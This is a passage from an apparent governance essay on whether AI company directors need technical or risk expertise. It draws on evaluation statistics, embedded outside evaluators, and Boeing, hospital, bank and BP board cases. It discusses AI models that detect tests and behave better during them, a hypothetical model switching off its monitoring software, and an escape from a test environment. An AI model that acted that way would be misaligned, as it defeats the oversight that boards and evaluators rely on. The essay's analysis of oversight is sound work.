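Nothing in the public sentence was false. A director at the summary level would have read it and moved on, while one at the questioning level would have asked how far below two the estimate was and how uncertain the staff were. Outsiders don't know which version Anthropic's directors saw or what they asked.

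The strongest alternative to having knowledgeable directors is getting a second opinion, as patients who know no surgery can do. Such patients also choose surgeons by their record, but a record is informative only if outcomes are frequent enough to judge by, and an executive who has been right about catastrophic risk so far may just have been lucky.

As for the third premise, management controls most of the evidence even when an outsider presents it. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, which METR approved. Such an arrangement can mislead a board even if executives don't lie, because they choose what to measure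 and what to put on the first page. Executives also sometimes hide problems. Gadinis lists corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did.

### Zero failures in 200 tests

Suppose staff test a new model 200 times for a dangerous behaviour, such as switching off the software that monitors it, and never see it. They report "0 of 200" to the board.

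Let *p* be the probability that the model misbehaves in any one use. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 of them is (1 − *p*)^200. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.0149, close to 3/200, or 1.5%. Statisticians call this shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean tests the rule of three, and it works whenever that number is large.

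A rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 cases in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but 200 tests are too few to establish that. A model that misbehaved once in every 200 uses would have a 37% chance of passing all 200 tests. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, the staff would need about three million tests without a failure.

The 1.5% bound also depends on the tests resembling real use and the graders noticing every failure. If the graders notice only half, the bound doubles to 3%.

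The bound does not hold if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If it recognised 150 of the 200 tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 50 show how it behaves the rest of the time, and the bound rises to 3/50, or 6%. If it recognised all 200, the result puts no limit on the rate in real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. As Gadinis notes, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes joint work with OpenAI which demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

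Directors at the three levels would respond to "0 of 200" with different questions:

| Level | Likely questions |
|---|---|
| Summary | Did the model pass? Is 200 the usual number? Are you comfortable with releasing it? |
| Questioning | What failure rate can 200 tests rule out, and what rate could we tolerate? Who chose the tests? Could the model recognise them, and how did you check? What result would have made you stop? |
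| Research | Does the behaviour appear if we deliberately train the model to show it? What happens if we suppress the internal signals that accompany recognising a test? Can I run my own variants? |

Management could answer every summary-level question truthfully and reassuringly without mentioning the 15,000. The research-level questions are the most searching, but answering them requires experiments that a part-time director has neither the time nor the staff to do. A director at the questioning level can find out whether anyone has done those experiments.

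### Outside evaluators as a substitute

A board can hire technical advisers instead of appointing directors with technical knowledge. Directors already rely on auditors for the accounts and on lawyers for the law, and outside AI researchers have been working inside both companies since autumn 2026. If these researchers can challenge management's evidence, perhaps the directors don't need to be able to do so themselves.

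Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

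This is a considerable change from the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of an internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, but it redacted nothing. Both AI companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

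Better access has not yet given the public much more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

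OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is examining misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
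- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles a contractor more than an inspector.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).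 She said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Directors can see findings that evaluators may not publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most useful terms for this. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take disputes directly to it. Kolter, Christiano and their colleagues should therefore learn things about unreleased models that the public will not. It is unclear whether METR reports to Anthropic's board or Trust as well as to the public. Delaware law entitles directors to inspect company records for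 purposes connected with their duties, so they could ask for the redacted evidence if they knew what to ask for.

These arrangements weaken the third premise, since management is no longer the only source of evidence. They weaken the second less, because a director still has to interpret what the evaluators report. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. A board that receives such an uncertain finding alongside a more confident one from management has to decide which to act on. Evaluators cannot vote, and the company decides whether to invite them back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

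Good advisers can replace most of the research-level knowledge a board might want. They are a poor substitute for the knowledge to ask good questions, which directors need to choose advisers, set their task and notice when two reports have both left something out.

### Shared blind spots and outdated knowledge

Another objection is that people from a field share its mistakes. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers tend to worry about the same dangers. A board that defers to its one expert will overlook the dangers that person overlooks.

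Until recently, outside evaluators often examined only the final version of an AI model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing just before release also misses models that a company uses only internally, which may pose some of the gravest dangers. An accident investigator from another industry, with no knowledge of AI, might well have asked at what stage the product first becomes dangerous. But the people who had already published warnings about testing too late, including METR in January 2025, came from inside the field. The example supports a board that combines AI specialists with people who have handled danger in other fields.

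Hiring advisers does not solve the problem either, because they usually come from the same circles. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all. That seems too strong, given that METR publicly disputed Anthropic's wording on the factor of two, but friendship could still keep some questions from occurring to anyone.

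Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it would need harder ones to put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). A director who stopped doing research three years ago may never have used the tests that staff now rely on, and may overrate their old experience, which is arguably worse than knowing they are ignorant.

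Technical knowledge goes out of date fastest at the research level. At the questioning level, questions about sample size, the choice of tests and what result would have stopped a release are much older than modern AI, and will probably remain useful for as long as companies test things. Some knowledge at this level does need updating. A statistician trained in medicine would know the rule of three, but not that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested, because bacteria and drugs cannot do this. A board could keep up with such developments through a briefing every few months, preferably from someone who does not report to the chief executive.

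### Boeing and the duty to monitor

The best-documented case of a board failing to monitor a technical danger concerns Boeing's 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

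Three months after the second crash, the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, allowing a shareholder suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to proceed. The company had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Since the *Caremark* ruling in 1996, shareholders had been able to sue directors for failing to oversee a company, but they had to show bad faith, meaning that the directors had made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or had set one up and consciously ignored it. Such suits almost always failed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", yet according to the complaint the board had no committee for it, no regular discussion of it and no rule that management must report on it. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. The company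 complied with food regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed its main part to go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations as true without a trial. They alleged that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk. The full board set aside no regular time for safety, and employees' safety complaints had no route to it. The directors' first call about the Lion Air crash took place more than three weeks after it and was optional. They accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. Zurn found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged both kinds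 of bad faith, including that the directors ignored the warning of the first crash.

Several of Boeing's directors had technical or operational experience. The chief executive and chair, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine. Many directors had come from insurance, health care, finance or politics, including a former White House chief of staff and a former US trade representative. At least some of the board could probably have questioned an engineer about a system that depended on one sensor, but they had no regular occasion to do so.

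After the Lion Air crash, a director who knew little aeronautics could usefully have asked how many more crashes Boeing should expect if the 737 MAX kept flying unchanged. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, estimated that in that case there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

The directors settled in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight within a year, and to keep at least three such directors. It also agreed to separate the posts of chair and chief executive and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf. The expertise clause is fairly loose, since someone who had overseen the safety of medical devices would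 presumably satisfy it without knowing how aircraft work.

The law in *Marchand* and *Boeing* concerns monitoring, and neither court required directors to have technical knowledge. The parties agreed to that requirement in the Boeing settlement. A board could meet its legal duty with a safety committee, regular reports and a record of discussing them, even if nobody on the committee could tell a good report from a bad one. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic already have such committees, so a plaintiff would find it harder to bring the Boeing claim against their directors, even if those directors had little technical knowledge.

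Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, and it recruited directors with backgrounds in engines, military aviation and naval nuclear power. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. Knowledgeable directors had not prevented a basic manufacturing lapse, though it is impossible to know how many other lapses they had caught by asking questions.

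The Boeing case shows that directors with relevant careers will not necessarily ask about safety, and that they need a regular time to discuss it and a source of information about it. It does not show how much technical knowledge helps once they have both. The case is well known because the aircraft crashed, and nobody has compiled a matching record of boards with similar members whose products never failed. Boeing's directors also served shareholders and had no safety mandate. Many hospitals have clinicians on their boards, and there are enough hospitals for researchers to compare boards with clinicians to boards without them.

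## What hospital boards show about seating practitioners

Hospitals are the best-studied parallel to companies with a safety mandate. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals are nonprofits, as Gondi, Kishore and McWilliams (2023) note in *Professional Backgrounds of Board Members at Top‑Ranked US Hospitals*, and their directors must oversee the quality and safety of care as well as strategy and finance. Hospitals also record deaths, infections and readmissions, and statisticians can adjust these figures for how ill the patients were. Researchers can then compare the figures with the number of clinicians (doctors, nurses and other health professionals) on each board. The same comparison among AI developers with mission guardians would cover only two companies.

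A clinician on a hospital board plays roughly the same role as an AI researcher on an AI company's board. Both have done the work that can cause harm and have a fair chance of noticing when a report about it leaves something out.

### Who sits on hospital boards

England's public hospitals belong to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, semi-independent bodies that must each, by law, have a doctor and a nurse among their executive directors. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* (Chambers, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical board has 11 to 14 members, most of them independent outsiders. All members share responsibility for the hospital's performance, so the medical and nursing directors vote alongside the people who supervise them.

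Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, found from the trusts' annual reports for 2006 to 2009 that 26% of directors were clinicians, with doctors making up 14% and nurses and other health professionals 12%. Most of the clinicians were executives, and only about 6% of chairs had a clinical background.

American states mostly let hospitals decide whether to seat practitioners on their boards. In 2018 almost a third of boards had no physician and almost two-thirds had no nurse. Gondi and colleagues examined the boards of the 20 hospitals that *US News & World Report* ranked highest in 2022. Fifteen hospitals published lists of their directors, with 567 names in all, and the researchers could classify 529 by employer. Of those, 44% came from finance, mostly people who led banks, private equity funds and wealth managers. Health professionals made up 14.6%, nearly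 all of them physicians, and nurses made up 0.9%.

Gondi and colleagues thought these figures might support the complaint that big hospitals put money first. Michael Peregrine, a corporate governance lawyer, and David Jarrard, whose firm also works with hospitals, disagreed in *New study of hospital board members is highly flawed, but still noteworthy*, published in Becker's Hospital Review. They pointed out that tax rules and conflict-of-interest standards limit how many clinicians a nonprofit hospital can seat. Large hospital systems also have subsidiaries with their own boards, where more clinicians may serve, and any board needs several kinds of expertise. But they agreed that a health system board without a doctor "is operating blindly".

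The point about conflicts applies mainly to a hospital's own staff, and a hospital can avoid them by recruiting a doctor who works elsewhere. A better reason for caution is the size of these boards. They average 38 members, so 14.6% is about five health professionals per board. The physicians' share, 13.3%, is almost the same as on the English boards, but the American boards have a smaller share of nurses.

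The working paper *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025, revised January 2026) examines where the medical knowledge on a board comes from. It compares 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with 14 publicly traded for-profit systems, using data from 2009 to 2018, and includes research on directors' careers for some of these systems.

| | Nonprofit systems | For-profit systems |
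|---|---|---|
| Average number of directors | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Employees below executive level, per board | 1.19 | 0 |
| Medical doctors, among directors with ties to the system | 43% | 0% |
| Outside directors who have worked in health care | 39% | 61% |
| Outside directors who have worked in hospitals | 25% | 47% |
| Outside directors whose current job is in finance | 12% | 28% |
| Median yearly pay of an outside director | Usually none | $270,000 |
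| Median shareholding of an outside director | None | $594,000 |

Nonprofit hospital boards get much of their medical knowledge from the hospitals' own staff, while for-profit systems recruit outsiders who know the industry. A nonprofit's outside directors, who are supposed to question the staff, are about half as likely as their for-profit counterparts to have worked in a hospital. Finance backgrounds are also much less common in this sample than at the 15 top-ranked hospitals, where the share was 44%. The two studies classified people differently, but the 44% is probably typical of elite academic hospitals and not of nonprofits in general.

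Lewellen and colleagues think nonprofit boards may be less well equipped to monitor management because they are large, include more people with conflicts of interest, and have members with little money at stake. Nonprofit chief executives earned more when profits rose, but not when the quality of care did. In a wider sample of about 4,300 hospitals, however, nonprofits did better than for-profits on deaths, readmissions and patients' willingness to recommend the hospital. Nonprofits averaged 0.08 standard deviations on an index combining the three, and for-profits averaged −0.29. These figures are unadjusted, and the two kinds of hospital may differ in wealth and location. Still, the averages suggest that a board can score badly on the usual tests of good governance while its organisation serves the public comparatively well.

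### Boards with more doctors

Veronesi and colleagues also asked whether English trusts with more clinicians on the board gave better care. Their data covered three years, with 102 trusts in the last year and fewer in the first two, for a total of 240 observations. They measured quality mainly by a regulator's rating of each trust from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent), which was based on 67 standards and indicators in 2008/9. They controlled for the board's size, independence and gender balance, and for the trust's size, income, legal status, teaching role, patients' age and population served.

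Trusts with more doctors on the board tended to have better ratings. The predicted chance of the top rating was 22.8% for a board at the 25th percentile, where doctors held 8.3% of the seats, and 30.2% for one at the 75th, where they held 18.2%. On a board of about twelve, that is the difference between one doctor and two. The law already requires one, so the study mostly concerns the value of a second.

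The result is statistically fragile. With the full set of controls, the doctors' share is significant only at the 10% level, and the share of all clinicians together falls just short of that level. The ratings also relied heavily on hospitals' self-assessments, which critics accused hospitals of inflating. Veronesi and colleagues found no significant effect for nurses and called their influence negligible, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the doctors'.

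They repeated the analysis with a mortality ratio, which compares the deaths in a hospital with the number expected for its patients, so that 100 means as many as expected. The link with doctors was clearer on this measure. Based on the coefficients, a hospital with two doctors on its board would have a ratio about six points lower than a hospital with one, or roughly one fewer death in every seventeen. That is an implausibly large effect for one extra director. Hospitals with a second doctor on the board probably also differed in ways the researchers could not control for, such as having money to spare.

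Good hospitals may also attract doctors to their boards. To check for this, Veronesi and colleagues tested whether each board's membership in one year predicted the hospital's rating the next year, and it did. But a hospital that was well run in 2007 may have been well run in 2008 for the same reasons, whoever was on the board. They also used instrumental variables, a method that requires variables that affect quality only through the number of doctors on the board. They chose the size of the population served and the chief executive's professional background. The chief executive's background is a doubtful choice because a chief executive can affect care in many ways besides changing the number of doctors on the board.

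Other studies add only limited support. Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, reviewed 19 quantitative studies and found that most reported better results where clinicians held senior positions. But 84% of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different hospitals at one time instead of following the same hospitals as their leaders changed. Only four of the 19 related a board's membership to quality of care. Veronesi's team wrote two of those four, both about English trusts, and a third, by Prybil, covered only 14 American hospitals.

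In the fourth study, Bai and Krishnan compared 142 American nonprofit hospitals and found that those with physicians on the board tended to score higher on process of care, which roughly measures whether patients received the recommended treatment. A board can influence this score more directly than it can influence deaths, because management can change a procedure within months. The study was cross-sectional, though, so it cannot rule out that well-organised hospitals were more likely to invite physicians to join.

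The largest study in the review, by Succi and Alexander, covered 1,220 American hospitals and found that those with more physicians on their boards and in management had higher operating costs per admission. That need not count against physicians on a board with a safety mandate, because directors who insist on safer care may well spend more. But Succi and Alexander measured only cost, so their result doesn't show whether the extra money improved safety, made the medical staff more comfortable or achieved nothing. Brickley and colleagues studied 228 nonprofit hospitals and found that donations were lower when physicians had a larger role on the board. Donors may distrust a board run by the people they are funding, or each physician may take a seat that a wealthy donor would otherwise have had.

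Closer studies of boards found that practitioners can disappoint. Veronesi and Keasey found that clinicians' influence varied widely across 22 NHS organisations, especially where finance dominated the discussion. Addicott found that some doctors on the boards of five cancer networks promoted their own speciality first. According to Chambers and colleagues, Veronesi and Keasey also found that boards made up largely of health professionals and insiders were often poor at listening to anyone else. An AI company could have similar trouble if its board has one researcher whom the other directors ignore, or several who all favour the same approach to safety.

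### Doctors who run hospitals

Some of the evidence people cite for putting clinicians on boards is about chief executives. A chief executive runs the hospital every day, while an outside director sees it a few times a year, so a background that helps a chief executive may not help an outside director.

Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011) found a strong association between American hospitals' quality rankings and having a physician as chief executive. She warned that this did not establish that physicians did the job better. Veronesi and colleagues found no significant link between the chief executive's background and English quality ratings. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) reviewed eight studies, all cross-sectional. Four favoured medical leaders, two were mixed, one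 found no difference, and one, which ranked hospitals by their presence on the web, favoured non-medical leaders.

Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, have much stronger evidence, because they followed hospitals through a change in how the state hired chief executives. Chile introduced open competition and better pay for these posts, and its public hospitals adopted the new system at different times, so Muñoz and Otero could compare hospitals that had just adopted it with others that had not yet. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by about 8% over three years, from an average of 2.6%. Healthier patients did not explain the fall, and a change of chief executive without the reform had no such effect.

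Before the reform, 99% of chief executives were doctors. By 2019 the share had fallen to 53% in hospitals that had adopted it. The fall in deaths came mainly from hospitals whose new chief executive had studied management, where deaths fell by about 9%. Among chief executives with management training, doctors and non-doctors did about equally well. Muñoz and Otero note that the training may not be the cause, since better managers may be more likely to study management. They also cite research by Janke, Propper and Sadun, who found little evidence that individual chief executives made any difference to English NHS hospitals.

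The Chilean result suggests that technical knowledge is not sufficient for every senior post. It applies less to directors, whose job is to question managers. It also does not show that medical knowledge is useless, since nearly every hospital had plenty of doctors below the chief executive.

Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, studied whole executive teams in American nonprofit hospitals. She asked whether clinicians respond differently to money, which is close to the question a safety mandate raises. In 2012 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to penalise hospitals whose patients returned too often after treatment for heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. A parallel scheme rewarded high quality. Glenn compared 62 hospitals that had at least one doctor among their executives throughout 2010–2014 with 389 that never had one, giving more weight to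 those whose earlier trends matched (synthetic difference-in-differences).

Both groups reduced readmissions from about 21%, but teams without doctors reduced them by about 0.3 percentage points more than teams with doctors, and by 0.6 points more than teams in which over a fifth of the executives were doctors. Glenn found no clear difference in deaths, and no significant difference when she looked only at chief executives. For-profit hospitals responded almost exactly as nonprofits without doctors on their executive teams did.

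It may seem odd that doctors would do less to improve care. Glenn's explanation is a model in which executives choose a level of quality, *θ*, to maximise

*απ*(*θ*) + (1 − *α*)*u*(*θ*),

where *π* is profit, *u* is the value they put on patients' welfare, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to profit. If extra quality only costs money, executives with a high *α* choose less of it. Once an insurer pays for quality, their wish for profit pushes them to improve, and they improve more than executives with a low *α*, who already cared about quality for its own sake.

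On this account, the doctors' weaker response reflects their commitment to patients. The model also implies that they provided better care before the payments began, but Glenn compared changes over time, so she did not test that. A less flattering explanation is that the doctors were slower managers. Readmissions are also an ambiguous target. Glenn cites Gupta's finding that around 40% of the national fall came from hospitals being more selective about which patients they took back. She saw no sign that the overall mix of patients changed differently between the two kinds of team, but she had no data on individual patients.

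Whichever explanation is right, people with different training responded differently to the same financial incentive. Anyone who ties executives' pay at an AI company to a numerical safety target should expect the executives who care most about money to hit it fastest, whether or not the product becomes safer.

### What boards do with their meetings

*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on how boards spend their time. In the most rigorous board survey it covers, Jha and Epstein (2010) collected 722 responses from American hospital boards and compared hospitals with good and poor records on 19 standard care practices. Quality was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of hospitals. Only 42% spent at least a fifth of the board's time on it, and 72% regularly reviewed a dashboard, a short table of key measures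 such as infection rates. High-performing hospitals were significantly more likely to do each of these things and to have a quality committee.

Jiang and colleagues found similar habits in 2008, when they surveyed chief executives and hospital presidents at 387 hospitals. Three-quarters said that quality had its own item at most or all board meetings, and 83% said that the board followed up on corrective action after patients were harmed. Boards were less active where they might have made management uncomfortable. Quality was part of the chief executive's performance review at 55% of hospitals, and only 42% of boards helped set the agenda for discussing quality. A board that leaves that agenda to management will probably hear about the safety questions management has already answered.

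In 2009 the same team published a study of 490 hospitals that looked at practice and background together. Hospitals did better on 20 measures of care, and on deaths from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, when the board had a quality committee with strong physician leadership. Tsai and colleagues (2015), whose work Gondi and colleagues summarise, identified a way boards may affect care. Managers monitored clinical quality more closely where boards paid more attention to it.

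Self-reporting weakens much of this evidence. Both of Jiang's surveys were answered by chief executives, who have an interest in describing their boards as attentive. The *AHA National Governance Report* (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2026) also relies on answers from chief executives, at 1,059 hospitals and systems. In a Canadian survey that Parand and colleagues cite, 55% of board chairs rated their board's oversight of quality as very or extremely effective, although only 43% of boards discussed quality and safety at every meeting. Cause and effect are also uncertain here, because a shortage of money may both leave a hospital's board little time for infection rates and harm its patients.

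The effects of a board's practices are hard to separate from those of its members' backgrounds. Findings on committees and agendas are more consistent than those on doctors, but this does not establish that practice matters more than background. In 1997 Weiner and colleagues found that boards with more medical participation were more engaged in improving quality. If doctors help mainly by getting the board to talk about patients, a study that treats discussion and doctors as rival explanations will attribute the benefit to the discussion. Veronesi and colleagues did not measure how boards spent their time, so they could not tell whether the second doctor changed the agenda or joined boards that already had a good one.

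The failure at Mid Staffordshire, an English NHS trust, shows that having practitioners on the board is not enough. The trust was under the same legal requirement for a doctor and a nurse as the rest of the NHS. Its board nevertheless concentrated on financial strategy and was largely unaware of daily conditions in the hospital. A public inquiry under the lawyer Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the board was ultimately accountable for serious failings in care. As at Boeing, the board included people with relevant careers but was not paying attention to the danger.

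A board can adopt new practices at its next meeting, whereas finding a good practitioner may take years. Training falls somewhere in between, and hospitals seem to neglect it. The Governance Institute, which has an interest in selling board education, estimated in April 2026 that about 70% of American hospital boards had no continuing-education requirement. In Jiang's 2008 survey, only about half of the boards were working to improve their members' understanding of quality.

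### From hospitals to AI companies

Hospital studies modestly support having practitioners on a board, and give somewhat stronger support to having them lead a committee that regularly reviews safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Kolter, resembles the arrangement in Jiang's 2009 study, while Anthropic's committee has no AI researcher to lead it. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was like the only doctor on an English hospital board. Now two experts can disagree in front of the other members, which may be a large part of a second expert's value, though no hospital study has tested this.

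The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the clinicians on English boards were executives. They knew the wards, and their colleagues had reason to trust them, but they were overseeing an organisation that employed them. Kolter and Christiano come from outside and know OpenAI's systems less well than its staff do. The closest equivalent to the English rule would be a law that gave a company's head of safety a voting seat on its board. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given its head of safety such a seat. A director in that position could tell the board directly about a problem the chief executive preferred to play down, but would depend on the chief executive for a job.

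A related American study, *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, found that nonprofit hospitals with the chief executive on the board had higher quality, but they also had higher executive pay and prices and served fewer low-income patients. The researchers estimated that the social costs probably exceeded the benefits, although they warned that the associations might not be causal.

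Hospitals and AI companies differ most in how often harm occurs. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year and Chile's average death rate would have about 520 deaths a year. An 8% fall would prevent about 42 deaths a year, or 125 over three years, roughly three times the ordinary random variation over that period. A hospital board can therefore learn from its own results, and a researcher can learn from the results of a hundred hospitals. Some AI harms, such as models giving bad medical advice and users getting past safeguards, also happen often enough for a company to count, and the hospital evidence should apply reasonably well to them.

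A catastrophic loss of control is different, because the count stays at zero until it is too late to learn from it. A board that wants to prevent one has to watch for earlier signs, as hospital boards do when they track infections and medication errors. It could track whether monitors were switched off during a test, or whether a model has crossed a danger threshold without new safeguards. Hospitals know from long experience which measures predict deaths, but AI companies have no such record, so their boards have to judge which signs matter. Practitioners are probably better placed than most to make that judgement. An AI researcher may therefore be more useful to an AI company's board than a second doctor is to a hospital's, although death counts could not confirm this.

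## Expertise in risk

A director with risk expertise has worked as a specialist in watching for early signs of rare disasters. Banks, airlines, drug companies, refineries and armed forces all employ such specialists.

Risk expertise overlaps with technical knowledge, which concerns how a product fails, and with financial expertise, which concerns how money is made and lost. Someone can gain a great deal of financial expertise by running a fund or auditing accounts without ever enforcing a limit on a colleague who wanted to exceed it. People who manage risk learn mostly about organisations, including why warnings fail to reach anyone who could act on them and how a team comes to treat a limit as negotiable.

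Suppose an AI company has two candidates for its safety committee. One ran a large bank's risk department but has never trained a model. The other is a machine learning professor who has never run an incident review, a formal inquiry into what went wrong and why nobody stopped it. Suppose both had received OpenAI's internal reports on the Hugging Face incident, in which staff patched a crashed server and resumed testing three days later.

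The professor would probably know whether the company's patch had closed only one way out of the test environment or all of them. The banker would not know this, but would ask who had the authority to stop the tests, whether that person answered to the team running them, and who had agreed to restart them so soon. A professor may not think to ask these questions, since a failed experiment in a university laboratory seldom harms anyone outside it. A director with only financial expertise might instead ask what the incident could cost in lawsuits.

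### What regulators require

American law requires large banking companies to have a director with experience in managing risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up risk committees on their boards. The resulting rule, Regulation YY, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014). At bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets, the committee must have at least one member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms".

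The committee's chair must be independent and must not have worked for the company in the previous three years. The company also needs a chief risk officer with the same kind of experience, whose pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. This officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so the expert on the board has a counterpart in management who can bypass the chief executive.

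Congress asked only for experience at large, complex firms. Wishnick points out in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that the Federal Reserve added the word "financial". The Code of Federal Regulations keeps the broader wording for foreign banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. On a literal reading, a former head of safety at an airline could be the risk expert at one of those banks but not at JPMorgan Chase.

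Outsiders cannot easily check whether a bank has complied. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, read the published biographies of risk committee members and found it "impossible to objectively decide" whether a committee included an expert. *What's a Risk Expert?*, in the trade magazine Bank Director, reported that few large banks had a director with formal risk management experience. In 2012, the year JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, its risk committee included the president of the American Museum of Natural History and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985, according to Bank Director.

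Oil and chemical companies are a closer parallel to AI developers, because the harm they most need to prevent is a single accident that kills people. On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled as workers restarted a unit. The resulting explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) issued its first urgent recommendation, that BP convene an independent panel. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel.

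The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which means preventing falls and similar injuries, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP mistook its reduced injury rate for evidence that its refineries were well protected against explosions, according to a panel statement quoted by CBS News. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if it took a fall in harmful answers per million conversations as evidence that a loss of control had become less likely. The two harms have different causes, and a director who has worked in process safety would be quick to doubt that a drop in the first means a lower risk of the second.

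For board oversight, the panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years and that the board publish the progress, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The CSB proposed changing the board's membership. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* states that BP was to appoint an additional outside director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety".

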